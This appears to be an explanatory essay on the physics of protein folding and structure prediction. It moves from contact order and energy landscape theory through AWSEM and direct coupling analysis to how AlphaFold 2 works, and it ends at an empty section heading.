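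Plaxco and his colleagues found this pattern in experimental data, and theorists mostly explained it afterwards. Bringing distant parts of a chain together closes a large loop, which reduces the chain's entropy more than closing a small one and so tends to raise the barrier to folding. If this explanation is right, chemical crosslinks should speed up folding because they shorten the loops that remain to be closed, and they typically do. A modified contact order that allows for the shorter loops also accounted for the folding rates of eight crosslinked proteins.

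Simulations later reproduced the correlation too. In *Topological complexity, contact order and protein folding rates*, Faisca found that it emerged in lattice chains of 54 or more units and was particularly strong at 80 units.

Contact order doesn't explain how a sequence produces its fold, because calculating it requires the native structure. It also leaves much else unexplained. *A topological study of protein folding kinetics* uses a related measure, the number of contacts between residues far apart in the sequence, and finds an R² of 0.619 with the logarithm of the folding rate. Knowing this number therefore narrows the typical spread in that logarithm by only about 38 per cent. *Optimal prediction of folding rates and transition state placement* notes that contact order is less successful at locating the transition state or explaining why proteins of similar structure fold at different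 speeds. *Loop-closure principles in protein folding* (2007) reports that the correlation between folding rate and relative contact order becomes insignificant when proteins that fold through detectable intermediates are included. Chain length better predicts how fast those proteins fold.

The theory also came after the discovery of all-or-none folding. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* describes how small proteins that fold without detectable intermediates contradicted the older idea that proteins assemble step by step, and how landscape theory later explained them.

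### Models that keep only native contacts

If evolution has removed most of the conflicts from real proteins, a model should be able to leave out attractions between residues that do not touch in the native state. Structure-based models, also called Gō-type models, omit these attractions.

In *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein*, Miller and Wales show how much attractions between the wrong parts of a chain change its energy landscape. Their model is a chain of 46 beads whose lowest-energy shape is a barrel of four strands. In the original version, any two oily beads attract each other, so the strands can line up in many wrong positions. Miller and Wales mapped 500 low-energy valleys and the passes between them, and found several deep valleys separated by high barriers. Only 67 of the 500 had a route to the barrel on which each valley was lower than the one before. They then deleted every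 attraction between beads that do not touch in the barrel. The high barriers between low-energy shapes disappeared, and the farthest valley was now 15 steps from the lowest one by the shortest route, down from 24.

Miller and Wales removed the competing attractions from the second model, so its funnel is expected. Comparisons with real proteins are more informative. According to *The Dominant Folding Route Minimizes Backbone Distortion in SH3*, simulations with structure-based models reproduce the folding mechanisms observed in many individual proteins. These models leave out wrong contacts, so they should fail much more often if such contacts often controlled how real proteins fold. Their success is therefore indirect evidence for minimal frustration, even though each calculation needs a native structure and many of the mechanisms were known beforehand.

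Structure-based models can also capture fairly small differences between proteins. Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2017), in *Frustration, function and folding*, describe two related signalling proteins, IL-1β and IL-1Ra, with similar structures and stabilities. IL-1β folds more slowly, and simulations traced the difference mainly to two loops that create folding traps. Ooka, Liu and Arai (2022) review a simpler statistical model in *The Wako-Saitô-Muñoz-Eaton Model for Predicting Protein Folding and Dynamics*. It calculates a protein's free-energy landscape from its three-dimensional structure with little computation, and researchers use it to study folding intermediates and transition states.

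At best, folding tends to follow the pattern expected from the theory, in which averages govern the early stages and details of the sequence govern the late ones. The 2017 review includes an exception in two versions of a protein module called a PDZ domain. Their sequences and structures are nearly identical, but the early stages of folding varied with local conflicts between residues, while the late stages were robust.

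### Simulating every atom

*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011) reported a stronger test, because its simulations did not include the native structures. Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and his colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research simulated 12 small proteins, each for between 100 microseconds and a millisecond, and modelled the forces between atoms with a single energy function. The proteins repeatedly folded to the structures known from experiment and unfolded again.

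In *Native Contacts Determine Protein Folding Mechanisms in Atomistic Simulations* (2013), Robert Best, Gerhard Hummer and William Eaton used these simulations to ask which contacts matter. They compared how long each contact lasted while a chain was crossing the barrier and while it was unfolded. They also calculated how well the presence of a contact predicted that a crossing was under way. Q identified the transition state well in every protein that had a barrier. In almost all of the proteins, non-native contacts played no significant part in the folding mechanism. The main exception was α3D, a protein designed by humans. This fits the idea that natural selection removes conflicts that designers leave in, but a single protein is weak evidence for it.

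This is probably the best support for the theory's picture of folding. Theorists had used Q and native-only models for years before anyone could run such simulations, and the energy function could have produced a very different result. Best and his colleagues needed the native structures only for the analysis, to define Q. The main weakness is that only small, fast-folding proteins were practical to simulate for long enough, and these are the most likely to have smooth landscapes.

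Sormani, Rodriguez and Laio reanalysed one of the same simulations, of a small protein called the villin headpiece, in *Explicit Characterization of the Free-Energy Landscape of a Protein*. They calculated the free energy in the space of all the protein's central backbone carbon atoms instead of choosing Q in advance. They found a funnel, but it had 12 dimensions. A single coordinate can therefore be good enough to time a small protein's folding while leaving out much of its motion.

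### How rough are real landscapes?

Measuring TF/TG in a real protein is hard because, if the theory is right, the protein folds before it can freeze. Onuchic and colleagues cite an experiment on a dense, damp sample of legumin, a seed protein. The native protein unfolded at about 410 K. It could not refold, and on cooling it became glassy at 320 K, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. They think the ratio is higher for a single protein in water, since packing many chains together should raise the glass temperature. The experiment indirectly supports the condition that TF exceeds TG.

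Families of related proteins offer another estimate. In *Coevolutionary Information, Protein Folding Landscapes, and the Thermodynamics of Natural Selection* (2014), Faruck Morcos and his colleagues treated evolution as if it had sampled sequences at an effective temperature, Tsel. A low Tsel means that selection has favoured sequences with an unusually low energy in the native structure. The random energy model connects it to the other two temperatures:

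Tsel / TF = 2 / (1 + (TF/TG)²)

Tsel is therefore below TF if and only if TF is above TG. If TF/TG is 1.6, Tsel is 56 per cent of TF. Morcos and his colleagues found that Tsel was well below TF in every protein family they studied. This result agrees with minimal frustration, but it came long after the principle was proposed, and the calculation relies on known structures, an approximate energy function and the random energy model itself.

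Researchers can also look for conflicts within a single folded protein by comparing the energy of each native contact with the energies of many altered versions. *Frustration, function and folding* reports that, by this method, about 40 per cent of contacts in natural proteins are minimally frustrated, about half are neutral and around 10 per cent are highly frustrated. The highly frustrated contacts tend to lie in patches on the surface, often where the protein binds to others. This fits Bryngelson and colleagues' expectation that selection would leave some frustration in place. Their location also gives a reason for the remaining conflicts, since a residue that is good for binding may be bad for folding.

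The theory also allowed for folding without any barrier, known as downhill folding. Victor Muñoz and his colleagues reported in 2002 that a small protein called BBL folds this way. In all-or-none folding, every part of a protein should lose its structure at the same temperature, whereas without a barrier different parts can melt at different temperatures. Muñoz's group later followed BBL atom by atom and reported a wide spread of melting temperatures. Other researchers disputed the analysis, and Sadqi, Fushman and Muñoz (2007) replied in *Structural Biology*. The theory had allowed for downhill folding before these experiments, but it did not single out BBL, so neither outcome of the dispute would refute it.

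### One pathway or many?

The longest dispute is over whether the molecules of a protein all fold in the same order. Walter Englander and Leland Mayne argue that they do. Their main evidence comes from hydrogen exchange, in which hydrogen atoms on a protein's backbone swap places with hydrogen from the surrounding water unless the protein's own hydrogen bonds protect them. Experimenters fill an unfolded chain with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and let it begin to fold. After a chosen delay, they expose it for a few milliseconds to ordinary water under conditions that make swapping fast. Segments that have already folded keep their deuterium. The experimenters then cut up the protein and weigh the pieces to find which segments had folded in each group of molecules, whereas older methods gave only an average across all the molecules.

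In ribonuclease H, an enzyme of 155 residues, one helix and one strand formed first. A neighbouring helix and strand followed, then another helix, and the ends of the chain folded last. Less than 5 per cent of the molecules could have folded by any other route. In maltose-binding protein, which has 370 residues, all the molecules formed the same partly folded structure, with a time constant of 7 seconds, even though they had first collapsed quickly into a disordered ball, from which many routes might be expected. Englander and Mayne call the segments that fold as units foldons and put their size at about 20 residues.

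They also explain why earlier experiments seemed to show several routes. In cytochrome c, only about half the molecules had appeared to join their two end helices early. Some molecules had clumped together, and in others the helices had briefly separated during a 50-millisecond exposure. With a more dilute solution and a 10-millisecond exposure, all the molecules joined these helices in one early step.

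Foldons suggest another answer to Levinthal. If two segments of 20 residues search separately, with three states per residue, they have 2 × 3^20, or about 7 billion, shapes to search in total. At 10^13 shapes per second, that takes less than a millisecond. Each finished foldon then guides the next. Englander and Mayne doubt that a single residue could supply the bias of 2kT that Zwanzig and colleagues required, but they think a whole foldon could, with many contacts acting together.

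They criticize the funnel because it allows every realistic way of folding, including a single pathway, although many people have taken it to require many pathways. In *Behind the Folding Funnel Diagram* (2011), Martin Karplus criticized how the funnel is drawn. Its narrowing represents a loss of entropy, which hinders folding, but the drawing suggests that the walls guide the chain inwards. The drawing also leaves out the free-energy barrier that this loss helps to create.

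When Englander and Mayne restated their case in 2017, Eaton and Wolynes answered with a letter titled *Theory, Simulations, and Experiments Show that Proteins Fold by Multiple Pathways*. Their side has evidence too. *Dissecting Multiple Pathways in the Relaxation Dynamics of Helix–Coil Transitions* reports that no two simulated folding runs are identical in atomic detail, and that small proteins show several routes before and after the transition state.

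Experiments that pull on single molecules give more direct evidence. If a protein can unfold by two routes, their rates add, and a stronger pull can make the second route overtake the first. A graph of the logarithm of the unfolding rate against force then curves upwards. In *Reply to Alberti*, Zhuravlev, Hinczewski and colleagues argue that such a curve proves that the landscape has more than one dimension. Pulling experiments on a small protein module called the Src SH3 domain had found a switch between pathways. Alberti asked whether the switch would occur in living cells, and Zhuravlev and colleagues replied that this was a separate question. That is fair, but it means the experiments show which routes are available under force, not how many a protein normally uses.

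Part of the disagreement is about scale. Lindorff-Larsen and his colleagues looked at the order in which pieces of native structure appeared and found one dominant route in most of their 12 proteins, even though the individual atoms moved differently each time. Englander and Mayne accept that residues search in many ways while a foldon forms, and mention a case in cytochrome c where two foldons can form in either order.

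The answer also seems to depend on the protein. *Take home lessons from studies of related proteins* contrasts chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, whose folding responds to mutation in a very restricted way, with immunoglobulin-like domains, which can start folding from a different nucleus when their core, the solvent or the force on them changes. The review warns against judging a whole type of structure from one member. The same caution applies to the newer exchange method, which had published results for only two proteins, ribonuclease H and maltose-binding protein, when Englander and Mayne wrote. In 2020, *Synthesis runs counter to directional folding of a nascent protein domain* still described how intermediates connect as a matter of debate, and in 2026 *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways*, by Pennacchietti, Di Felice and colleagues, called the folding mechanism unresolved.

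The exchange experiments rule out the idea that every protein folds by many equally important routes, but they do not refute the theory behind the funnel. A minimally frustrated protein can have one dominant route if some of its native contacts are much stronger, or much easier to form, than others. Englander and Mayne themselves describe a simulation of cytochrome c that produced foldons in an order like the observed one. It used a Gō-type model with extra cooperation between contacts and a strong role for the protein's iron-containing group. To get that order, the modellers had to supply the native structure and details specific to cytochrome c. The general theory uses only a stability gap, a ruggedness and an entropy, which are not enough to predict which foldon forms first.

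## Why could the theory not predict the structure of a given protein?

A chain's stability gap, ruggedness and entropy are not enough to identify its native structure either. Suppose we list every compact shape of a chain with its energy, then reassign the same energies so that a different shape has the lowest energy. In the simplest version of landscape theory, the gap, ruggedness, entropy, TF and TG all stay the same. The formulas could therefore be identical for a chain that folds into a bundle of helices and one that folds into a barrel of strands.

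Telling one fold from another requires the actual energy of each shape. Bryngelson and Wolynes began with an expression for this energy, with one term for the state of each residue, one for neighbours along the chain, and one for residues that are far apart along the chain but touch in space. They then replaced these energies with random ones, which made the theory solvable but removed the information that distinguishes the folds.

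Landscape theory does estimate how hard it is to pick out the native state. The lowest-energy shape among Ω wrong ones should lie about √(2 ln Ω) units of ruggedness below the average, according to the formula for the lowest energy of a random chain. The easiest kind of prediction is threading, in which a program fits a sequence onto each known structure and chooses the one with the lowest energy. With 4,000 known structures, roughly the number in 1997, the lowest-energy wrong answer should be about 4.1 units below the average. For the 60-residue protein described earlier, with some 2 × 10^17 compact shapes, it should be about 8.9 units below. An energy function that puts the native state 6 units below the average would therefore succeed at threading but fail against the full set of compact shapes. *Learning To Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory* (Schafer, Kim and colleagues, 2013)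 makes the same point in general terms and places methods that assemble fragments of known proteins between these two extremes of difficulty.

Computing time is another difficulty. Bryngelson and colleagues note that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-complete for chains in general, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the chain's length. Natural proteins are probably among the easier cases, because selection has favoured sequences that fold. A program might then find the native state by slowly cooling a simulated chain, a method called simulated annealing, but only if the simulated energy landscape is close enough to the natural one.

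According to Schafer and colleagues, longer chains require a more accurate energy function if the energy landscape is random, but not if it is funnelled. An approximate energy function might therefore be good enough if it produced a funnel.

### Known structures as memories

In 1989, Mark Friedrichs and Peter Wolynes proposed building such a function from proteins whose structures were already known. They borrowed the idea from the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield had described in 1982. Each unit of the network has the value +1 or −1, and a pattern of values has the energy

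E = −Σ Jij Si Sj

To store a pattern, one sets each coupling Jij to the product of the two units' values in that pattern. Units that agreed in the pattern then lower the energy when they agree again. To store several patterns, one averages their couplings. A network that starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern moves to lower energy and usually recovers the original.

According to *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* (Parra, Komives and colleagues, 2025), when the network stores too many patterns, it first settles into mixtures of them. With still more patterns, it freezes into arrangements that resemble none of them and becomes a spin glass, like the magnets that inspired the theory of misfolded chains.

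Friedrichs and Wolynes used known protein structures as the stored patterns. Onuchic and colleagues write their associative memory energy function as

E = V₀ − Σμ Σi<j γij(μ) θ(rij − ri′j′(μ))

Here rij is the distance between residues i and j in the protein whose structure we want to predict, and ri′j′(μ) is the distance between the corresponding residues in the stored protein μ. The function θ is a bell curve that is highest when the two distances match. The weight γ depends on how similar the two pairs of residues are, and V₀ keeps the backbone realistic. Each stored protein therefore adds a small funnel towards its own shape. The funnels of the best-matching proteins combine into one large funnel if they agree. If they conflict, the landscape is rugged and the result depends on where the search begins.

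An early test used rubredoxin from one species of bacterium. The 80 stored structures included only one relative, the rubredoxin of another species, which differs at half of the positions in its sequence. The model still produced the right fold. But the simplest version of the model, like a Hopfield network, stopped working beyond a certain number of stored structures.

Retrieving a relative's structure is much easier than predicting a new one. Some later versions produced structures closer to the correct answer than any relative in the database, as in a 1998 prediction for a calcium-binding protein. Such predictions depended on good values for the weights γ. In the early models, researchers set these weights by hand, using rough ideas such as whether two residues were both hydrophobic, but Schafer and colleagues report that such intuition was not good enough.

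### A rule for learning the energies

In 1992, Richard Goldstein, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes found a systematic way to choose the weights. If natural proteins fold well because TF is high relative to TG, then a good energy function should make TF/TG as large as possible for proteins whose structures are known. For a given entropy, this is the same as maximizing the stability gap divided by the ruggedness.

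The mathematics is simplest if the energy is a weighted sum. Let ni be the number of contacts of type i in a shape, such as contacts between two particular amino acids, and let γi be the energy that each one contributes, so that E = −Σ γi ni. Two quantities summarize the training data:

- Ai is the number of type-i contacts in the native structure minus the average number in misfolded shapes.
- Bij is the covariance of ni and nj among the misfolded shapes, that is, how far the two numbers vary together.

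The gap is then A·γ, and the ruggedness is √(γ·Bγ). Setting the derivative of their ratio to zero gives A = μBγ, where μ is a constant, and therefore

γ = B⁻¹A

up to an overall scale. The scale does not affect the ratio, since doubling every weight doubles both the gap and the ruggedness. Onuchic and colleagues point out that this calculation, unlike folding itself, has no false minima in which to get stuck.

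For example, suppose there are two types of contact, and the native structure has one more of each than the average misfolded shape, so A = (1, 1). Among the misfolded shapes, the two counts vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. B is then a matrix with 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the rule gives weights of 1 and 0.25.

| Weights | Gap | Ruggedness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
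| 1 and 0.25 | 1.25 | √1.25 = 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | √5 = 2.24 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Equal weights give the largest gap, but they increase the ruggedness even more. Ignoring the more variable contact would be better than weighting it equally, but the best choice is to give it a quarter of the other contact's weight.

The right misfolded shapes are hard to find because they depend on the energies the modellers are trying to learn. The modellers start with an easy substitute, such as the native structure with its sequence shuffled, and calculate a first set of weights. They use these weights to simulate the chain, collect the misfolded shapes it visits, and recalculate A and B. They repeat this until the weights converge. They also discard the poorly sampled parts of B, because inverting B turns a very small variance into a very large weight, and a coincidence in the training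 set could otherwise dominate the energy function.

Goldstein's rule makes the energy function a learned model. Landscape theory determines what to maximize, but everything specific to real proteins comes from the known structures. Onuchic and colleagues noted that the approach had many mathematical parallels with the theory of learning in neural networks.

### AWSEM and its accuracy

Wolynes and his collaborators developed the model for more than two decades. By 2000 they were using the stored structures only to guide residues close together along the chain, and general contact energies for the rest. This let them predict the folds of helical proteins that had no relatives in the database. *Associative memory Hamiltonians for structure prediction without homology* extended the method to three protein domains of 81 to 115 residues that contain both helices and sheets.

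A later version added contacts through water. Garegin Papoian and Wolynes had found that they could not use simple contact energies to identify where two proteins bind if there was much water between the proteins. They therefore gave each pair of residues different energies depending on whether the residues were buried or exposed. This also improved predictions for single proteins.

The version called AWSEM (associative memory, water mediated, structure and energy model) appeared in 2012. Its energy function combines a backbone term with terms for contacts, burial, hydrogen bonds and short fragments of known structures. When the group tried to predict the structures of helical proteins without the fragments, using only water-mediated contacts and hydrogen bonds, the results were generally significantly worse.

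Schafer and colleagues review tests of AWSEM on proteins with known structures. They use a version of Q based on distances between residues. A structure with a Q of 0.4 is significantly similar to the native fold, and one with a Q of 0.7 is typically within a few ångströms of it (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom). With all relatives excluded from the database, the best structure for the smallest protein had a nearly perfect backbone. The best structure for the largest protein was recognizably similar to the native one but had errors in its local structure and in how its helices packed together.

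These results are for the best structure that the simulations reached, which can only be identified by comparing it with the correct one. A prediction has to choose a structure without knowing the correct one, for example by its energy. For Top7, a protein that David Baker's group had designed with a new fold, AWSEM came within 2.1 ångströms of the right structure. But it also produced several structures with wrongly paired strands and about the same energy, so energy did not clearly identify the right one.

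Blind tests avoid this problem. In CASP, a competition held since 1994, groups predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. In the 2002 round, a forerunner of AWSEM produced one of the best models submitted for the fold of target T0170. The group behind it also modelled a target from the 1998 round, but this was not a blind prediction because it used water-mediated energies that the group introduced only later. One good result shows that the method could compete with others on a suitable protein, but it is little evidence of how often the method would succeed.

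### Rival methods

Knowledge-based potentials were older than the associative memory model and easier to calculate. Sanzo Miyazawa and Robert Jernigan, among others, counted how often each pair of amino acids touches in known structures and converted the counts into energies:

Wij = −RT ln(Pij / Pref)

Pij is the observed frequency of the contact, Pref is the frequency expected by chance, and RT is the thermal energy per mole. A pair that touches twice as often as expected gets an energy of −0.69RT. These potentials were often good at judging whether a sequence suited a given structure, but much worse at folding a chain. Onuchic and colleagues cite lattice simulations by David Hinds and Michael Levitt in which the chains formed only about 30 per cent of their native contacts. *Can contact potentials reliably predict stability of proteins?* later reported that similar potentials still failed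 to reach native states consistently.

Landscape theory gives a reason for this weakness. The logarithmic formula follows from treating proteins as random chains, with TG as the temperature, so it ignores minimal frustration. The Goldstein rule also extracts more detail from the data. The Miyazawa–Jernigan table of energies for all pairs of amino acids can be reconstructed accurately from two patterns, which mostly reflect whether a residue is hydrophobic. Schafer and colleagues found that AWSEM's tables need about ten patterns.

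Fragment assembly was a stronger rival. Programs such as Rosetta, from Baker's group, build a chain from short pieces of known structures and try many combinations. The pieces give the backbone a realistic local shape, and Schafer and colleagues acknowledge that the method often gives high-quality predictions, particularly for smaller proteins. Larger proteins are harder because a rigid piece cannot easily move once the chain has collapsed. Lining up the strands of a sheet, for example, takes small adjustments that rigid pieces do not allow.

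If a protein had a close relative of known structure, the best way to predict its structure in 2013 was still to copy the relative's. This usually worked when the two sequences were more than 40 per cent identical. When AWSEM used only relatives as its stored structures, its best results were within a few ångströms of those from MODELLER, a standard program for this kind of copying. Schafer and colleagues thought the fundamental questions about how small proteins fold had been answered by then, but they wrote that no method could yet predict structures perfectly.

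### Why the predictions fell short

The clearest evidence suggests that the problem was the form of the energy functions. In *Elusive Unfoldability*, Vendruscolo and Domany tested whether simple contact energies could fold even one protein, the 46-residue crambin. Of the 210 possible pairs of amino acids, 117 can occur in crambin. Vendruscolo and Domany generated many wrong shapes with low energies and trained a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, to find 117 contact energies that would give the native structure a lower energy than any of the wrong shapes. A perceptron is guaranteed to find such energies if they exist. They concluded that such energies most probably do not exist, and *Folding Lennard-Jones proteins by a contact potential* later treated this as established.

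In this failure, wrong shapes had lower energies than the native structure, so a poor search cannot explain it. A shortage of known structures cannot explain it either, because the energies had to work for only one protein, whose structure was known. Vendruscolo and Domany also tried four published sets of contact energies, and minimizing the energy led to very different shapes even when they started from the native structure. They had earlier found contact energies that worked for a large family of proteins at once, but the wrong shapes in that work came from threading, which produces shapes that are much easier to rule out.

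Leonid Mirny and Eugene Shakhnovich reached a similar conclusion in *How to derive a protein folding potential?*. They suggested that the pairwise contact model was itself deficient, so no choice of the 210 numbers would make it work well for many proteins. The Goldstein rule cannot correct this kind of error because it only finds the best weights for the interactions the modeller has already listed. Papoian and Wolynes had to discover the role of water by studying where the earlier energies failed.

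More detailed energy functions did better. Vendruscolo and Domany describe one by Ming-Hong Hao and Harold Scheraga that folded crambin to within 1 or 2 ångströms of its native structure, although one could always find other structures with lower energies. AWSEM is also more detailed than a table of contact energies, so the crambin result for contact energies does not apply to it directly. But AWSEM had similar difficulty with Top7 because its energy function did not clearly separate the right structure from the wrong ones.

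Limited search was also part of the problem, at least for the associative memory models. Prentiss, Wales and Wolynes (2008), in *Protein Structure Prediction Using Basin-Hopping*, replaced simulated annealing with a method that jumps between local minima of the energy instead of crossing the barriers between them. For small proteins, it found structures that were lower in energy and closer to experiment. This suggests that the energy function favored more accurate structures and the earlier searches had stopped before finding them. With crambin's contact energies, by contrast, a better search would only have found more wrong structures.

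However, search and energy function are hard to separate, because a bad energy function makes searching harder. Bryngelson and Wolynes warned in 1987 that a prediction program with badly weighted rules, or one that neglected minimal frustration, would have a landscape like that of a spin glass. In 2019, Wang, Wei and colleagues still described widely used energy functions as usually ineffective for guiding a search (*Constructing effective energy functions for protein structure prediction through broadening attraction-basin*).

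The number of known structures limited how detailed an energy function could be. In 1997 there were about 4,000, but many were variations on the same folds, and Onuchic and colleagues counted only 200 distinct folds. That may be enough to fit a few hundred contact energies, but a function that also depends on each contact's surroundings has many more parameters, and some combinations of residues are rare. So the lack of data probably mattered less for the simple models, which would have failed even with more data, than for any attempt to replace them with much more flexible ones.

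The databases also held about 40,000 protein sequences in 1997, roughly ten for every known structure. Most of them could not contribute to the Goldstein rule, because A requires a native structure. Wolynes's group made some use of related sequences by averaging the energy function over a family, which partly cancelled the errors for individual sequences. But families of sequences also contain evidence of coevolution, in which changes at two positions are correlated, often because the positions touch. This evidence can show which residues far apart in the sequence touch in a particular protein family, without an energy function that works for all proteins. Martin, Lequerica Mateos and colleagues, in *Machine learning in biological physics*, describe its use to estimate contacts as a key early step towards better structure prediction.

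## How did learned models come to predict structures, and did theory help?

Positions that touch in a folded protein coevolve. If a mutation makes one residue bulkier, for example, the protein may work badly until another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. To find such pairs, researchers build a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related sequences from many species with one sequence per row and corresponding positions in the same column. *Starting at Go* (2023) dates the turn towards such statistical methods to around 2010, when it had become clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy.

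In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral, a structural biology blogger who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, dates the idea of inferring contacts from positions that vary together to 1994. The blogger explains that it barely worked for so long because two positions can vary together without touching when both touch a third.

### Separating direct from indirect correlations

In a simple example, three positions each hold an oily residue (+1) or a polar one (−1) equally often. Position 2 touches both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 are far apart. Touching positions match in 80 per cent of the sequences, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Positions 1 and 3 match when both of them match position 2 or neither does, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of the sequences. Their correlation is therefore 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, even though they don't touch. If positions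 4 and 5 do touch but have a correlation of only 0.3, ranking pairs by correlation wrongly puts 1 and 3 above them.

Martin Weigt and his colleagues introduced direct coupling analysis in 2009 to solve this problem. It treats the sequences of a protein family as samples from a Potts model, a relative of the spin models of magnets in which each site can have more than two states. Here a site is a column of the alignment, and its 21 states are the twenty amino acids and a gap. The probability of a whole sequence is

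P(A₁, …, A_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σi<j eij(Ai, Aj) + Σi hi(Ai) ]

The fields hi reflect how common each amino acid is at position i. The couplings eij reflect how strongly particular amino acids at positions i and j favour each other, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of the many distributions that could reproduce the observed frequencies of single amino acids and pairs, this one requires the fewest additional assumptions.

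The exponent, with its sign reversed, is an energy like that of a Hopfield network. Researchers start with the sequences and look for couplings that would produce them. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) calls this inverse statistical mechanics.

An exact solution is impractical, because Z is a sum over 21^L sequences, or about 4 × 10^92 for a protein of 70 residues. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, used mean-field theory, an approximation from the physics of magnets. It reduces the problem to inverting the matrix of correlations, C:

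eij = −(C⁻¹)ij

In the example, this gives the following couplings:

| Pair | Touching? | Correlation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 and 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | no | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | yes | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The approximation overstates the strongest couplings, whose true value is 0.69, but it correctly gives zero for the false pair. Real proteins are more complicated than this example, and *How pairwise coevolutionary models capture the collective residue variability in proteins* (2018) attributes their indirect correlations to networks of direct couplings acting together.

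Morcos and his colleagues tested direct coupling analysis on 131 protein families with at least 1,000 distinct sequences each. They ignored residue pairs close together along the chain and counted the others as contacts if they came within 8 ångströms. On average, 84 per cent of the 20 highest-ranked pairs were true contacts. In one family of DNA-binding domains, 19 of the top 20 were correct, compared with 13 for a simple measure of correlation. The difference was larger further down the list. If 70 per cent of the predictions had to be right, direct coupling analysis typically supplied 52 pairs and simple correlation only 5.

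Some apparent mistakes were also informative. In a protein whose copies assemble into a ring of seven, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart within a single copy but touched between neighbouring copies.

*Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design* (2016) tested the approach on artificial lattice proteins, for which the right answers are known exactly. New sequences drawn from the fitted Potts model were highly likely to fold correctly. Pairwise couplings can therefore capture much of what a family's sequences need to fold, at least in these simple proteins.

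José Onuchic, who had helped develop energy landscape theory, co-wrote the 2011 study. Martin and colleagues describe how researchers then combined predicted contacts with structure-based folding models to predict whole structures. Such models need a list of native contacts, and researchers could now get part of that list from a set of related sequences.

### The first AlphaFold

CASP, the blind competition for structure prediction, scores entries with the global distance test (GDT), which is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. Bouatta and colleagues explain that a score of about 70 means the overall fold is right, and about 90 means the atomic details are too. Progress slowed in the late 2000s, and in 2016 the best median score for proteins without a known relative was only about 40.

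Several groups had already begun to feed coevolution statistics into neural networks when DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. It used a convolutional network, a design developed for recognizing images. The network took in a table of coevolution statistics as if it were a picture and produced another table with a range of likely distances for every pair of residues. These distances often contradicted one another, so a separate program searched for a chain that fitted them as well as possible. The first AlphaFold raised the median score for proteins without a known relative to 58.9.

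In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) describes this last step as gradient descent on a "protein-specific potential". The first AlphaFold thus still minimized something like an energy, but it produced a new energy function for each protein instead of using one for all proteins.

John Jumper led the work on AlphaFold 2 at DeepMind. To learn how to build physics into a network, the team spent some time trying to predict structures without evolutionary data. In October 2018, they combined the resulting structure-building module with the first AlphaFold's distance predictions. The combination scored about 2 GDT points lower than the published system, but it suggested that a network could predict three-dimensional coordinates directly.

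### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, searches databases for related sequences, and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that works on two tables. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table holds information about how each pair of residues is related in space. The network can also use known structures of related proteins as templates, but *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (Jänes and Beltrao, 2024) notes that leaving the templates out makes little difference.

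The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that update both tables in turn. It relies on attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind large language models. Attention scores how relevant each item is to every other, then updates each item with an average of information from the rest, weighted by those scores. Each block also multiplies entries from pairs of alignment columns and adds up the results over all the sequences, much like calculating a correlation. This information goes into the pair table, which influences how attention works on the alignment.

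The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The designers therefore made the network update each pair using the other two sides of each triangle it belongs to. This made the geometric rule easier to learn, though they did not program it in.

A structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle and starts with all the triangles at the same point. Each triangle can move and turn freely, even if this breaks the chain. In an interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper explains that a connected chain of 300 residues is like a robot arm with 900 joints, and that adjusting all of them takes many steps, whereas separate residues can reach their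 places in four or eight. The module uses a form of attention that accounts for positions in space and gives the same result however the protein is turned. A conventional physical force field tidies up the finished structure, but this step does not make the prediction more accurate.

The whole network then runs again, normally three more times, with its previous output as an additional input. The team called this recycling and found that it improved accuracy markedly with little extra training time.

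AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally solved structures, using entries up to 30 April 2018. During training, the network had to place atoms correctly as seen from each residue in turn. It also had to fill in residues hidden in the alignment, which taught it to use coevolution without a built-in formula such as the Potts model. To get more training data, the team used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from experimental structures.

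The network also estimates its own accuracy. Its main confidence score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each residue and estimates how well the predicted distances to nearby atoms match those in the true structure. On 10,795 newer protein chains, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual accuracy. The team used the network's confidence to choose among the predictions of five trained versions.

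The method still depends heavily on related sequences. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but having more than 100 improves it little. Jumper and his colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right fold, but not to refine it.

### The 2020 assessment

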